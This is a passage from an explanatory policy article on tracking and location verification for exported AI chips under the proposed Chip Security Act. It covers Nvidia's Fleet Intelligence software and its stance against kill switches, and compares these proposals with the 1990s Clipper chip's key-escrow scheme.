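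CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET may consider the cost higher partly because its preferred system includes inspections, which need people. The number of landmarks seems manageable, since fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

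CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, because a chip company checking its own customers might not want to discover that one of them was a smuggler. It further recommends that a single organization be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, a landmark could show that a chip was in Malaysia, but no one would know whether it was supposed to be there.

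Location checks would do less than a lock, but BIS has little information to start with. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the bureau had no idea which exported chips to investigate first, and that location checks would separate those very likely not to have been smuggled from the rest. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips that a smuggler kept offline could not respond to a landmark, but their failure to respond would be a reason to inspect the buyer.

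### Potentially infeasible, or already on sale

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been much more positive in private. He said that when technical safeguards came up, its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that this is one lawmaker's account, that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company did not respond when asked to confirm it.

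But Nvidia's public record makes the account believable. In early 2025 the company said it could not track its products after selling them. It later acknowledged that it would be technically feasible to develop a system for reporting limited information, including location. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in.

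On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence. It described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance program was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee.

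The objection "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend. "Untested" is a better objection if it means untested against a hostile holder, because Fleet Intelligence's customers have agreed to use it and a smuggler would not. Voltgrid News also reports that the software's attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, and that a well-resourced adversary might fake a chip's location.

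Trade associations have asked for proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before the bill takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. It adds that prototypes already run on H100s and that the chips already transmit temperature and power data. The one-year deadline and CSET's suggested testing period, in which companies could try different methods, seem a reasonable answer to the associations, although neither would show how the system performs against a state.

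### Nvidia's rejection of kill switches

The bill had consequences in China before Congress voted on it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

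Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back door. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a remote shutdown function built into a chip would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, and that hackers and hostile governments would try to use it. He said features for finding or erasing a lost phone were not comparable because they are optional and the phone's owner controls them.

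This is a serious argument against a lock that anyone could trigger remotely. It applies less well to Petrie's licenses, which expire by themselves, although cutting off the supply of licenses would have the same effect a few days later. It is weaker still against the Chip Security Act, whose location checks could not turn anything off. Reber's distinction between optional and compulsory software does apply to those checks, and now also to Fleet Intelligence, since foreign cloud companies will have to use it to get Nvidia's chips.

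Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that the proposed tracking does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's precedent was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. It was an NSA-designed chip for telephones, meant to give the public strong encryption while still allowing wiretaps. Private buyers could choose whether to use it.

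Each Clipper chip had a permanent 80-bit number called a *unit key*. The government kept a copy, which it split in two by XOR, as in the four-bit example of key splitting. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one part and an office of the Treasury Department held the other. A wiretap was supposed to work like this:

1. Investigators got legal authorization and recorded the encrypted call. With each call, the chip also sent its serial number and the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its unit key.
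2. The investigators read the serial number and asked both agencies for their parts of the unit key.
3. They combined the parts, recovered the key for the call, and listened.

The split protected well against a burglar or a corrupt clerk at one of the agencies. It also meant that an investigator without authorization had to deceive two offices instead of one.

But both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president. Somebody also had to create each unit key before splitting it, and users couldn't check whether anyone had kept a complete copy. A unit key would open every call on its phone, including calls outside the period investigators were authorized to hear, so users had to trust investigators to stop listening and delete the key.

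Unlike the holder of a CIK, a Clipper user controlled neither part, so the split could not protect the user from the government as a whole.

The government also kept the chip's cipher secret, so independent researchers could not properly examine it. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a phone that American officials could listen to, and civil liberties groups feared that a voluntary standard would become compulsory. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw that let users keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and the program was effectively dead by 1996. (Early Fortezza cards had the same cipher and the same provision for government access.)

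### How far the comparison holds

A location check is much less intrusive than Clipper, while a license is in one respect more so:

| | Clipper chip | Location check | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities hold | Both parts of every unit key | Records of where chips are | The keys that sign licenses |
| What a thief could do with it | Decrypt users' calls | Find out where data centers keep their chips | Run chips without approval |
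| What happens if the authorities refuse to cooperate | The phone still works | The chip still works | The chip stops |

Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reasonably reply that a location check does not create a store of keys to anyone's data. A stolen list of chip locations would be embarrassing and might help a saboteur, but it would not reveal a model or a customer's files. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the bill, says its aim is to tag each chip "so we can tell what country it goes to".

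Clipper is a better precedent on trust. The owner of a secure data center might wonder what a future update would add to software that a foreign government required. Clipper's buyers could also choose other encryption products, and buyers of AI chips may eventually have good alternatives to American ones. The June text allows for this by letting the Secretary waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness and there were enough foreign chips without such mechanisms. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

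Blaze's discovery is also relevant, though not quite in the way critics use it. It let the phone's own user escape the government's control, as a smuggler would try to escape a location check, but it did not let hackers into anyone's phone.

The comparison with licenses is closer because licenses also give a distant authority lasting power over a machine someone else owns. Requiring two American agencies to sign every license would protect the owner no better than a Clipper user, because both agencies would answer to the same president. The members of Foster's four-of-six quorum would not all answer to one president.

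Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Foreign buyers will want to know who holds the signing keys, and Clipper's failure suggests that naming two US government agencies as the holders won't reassure them.
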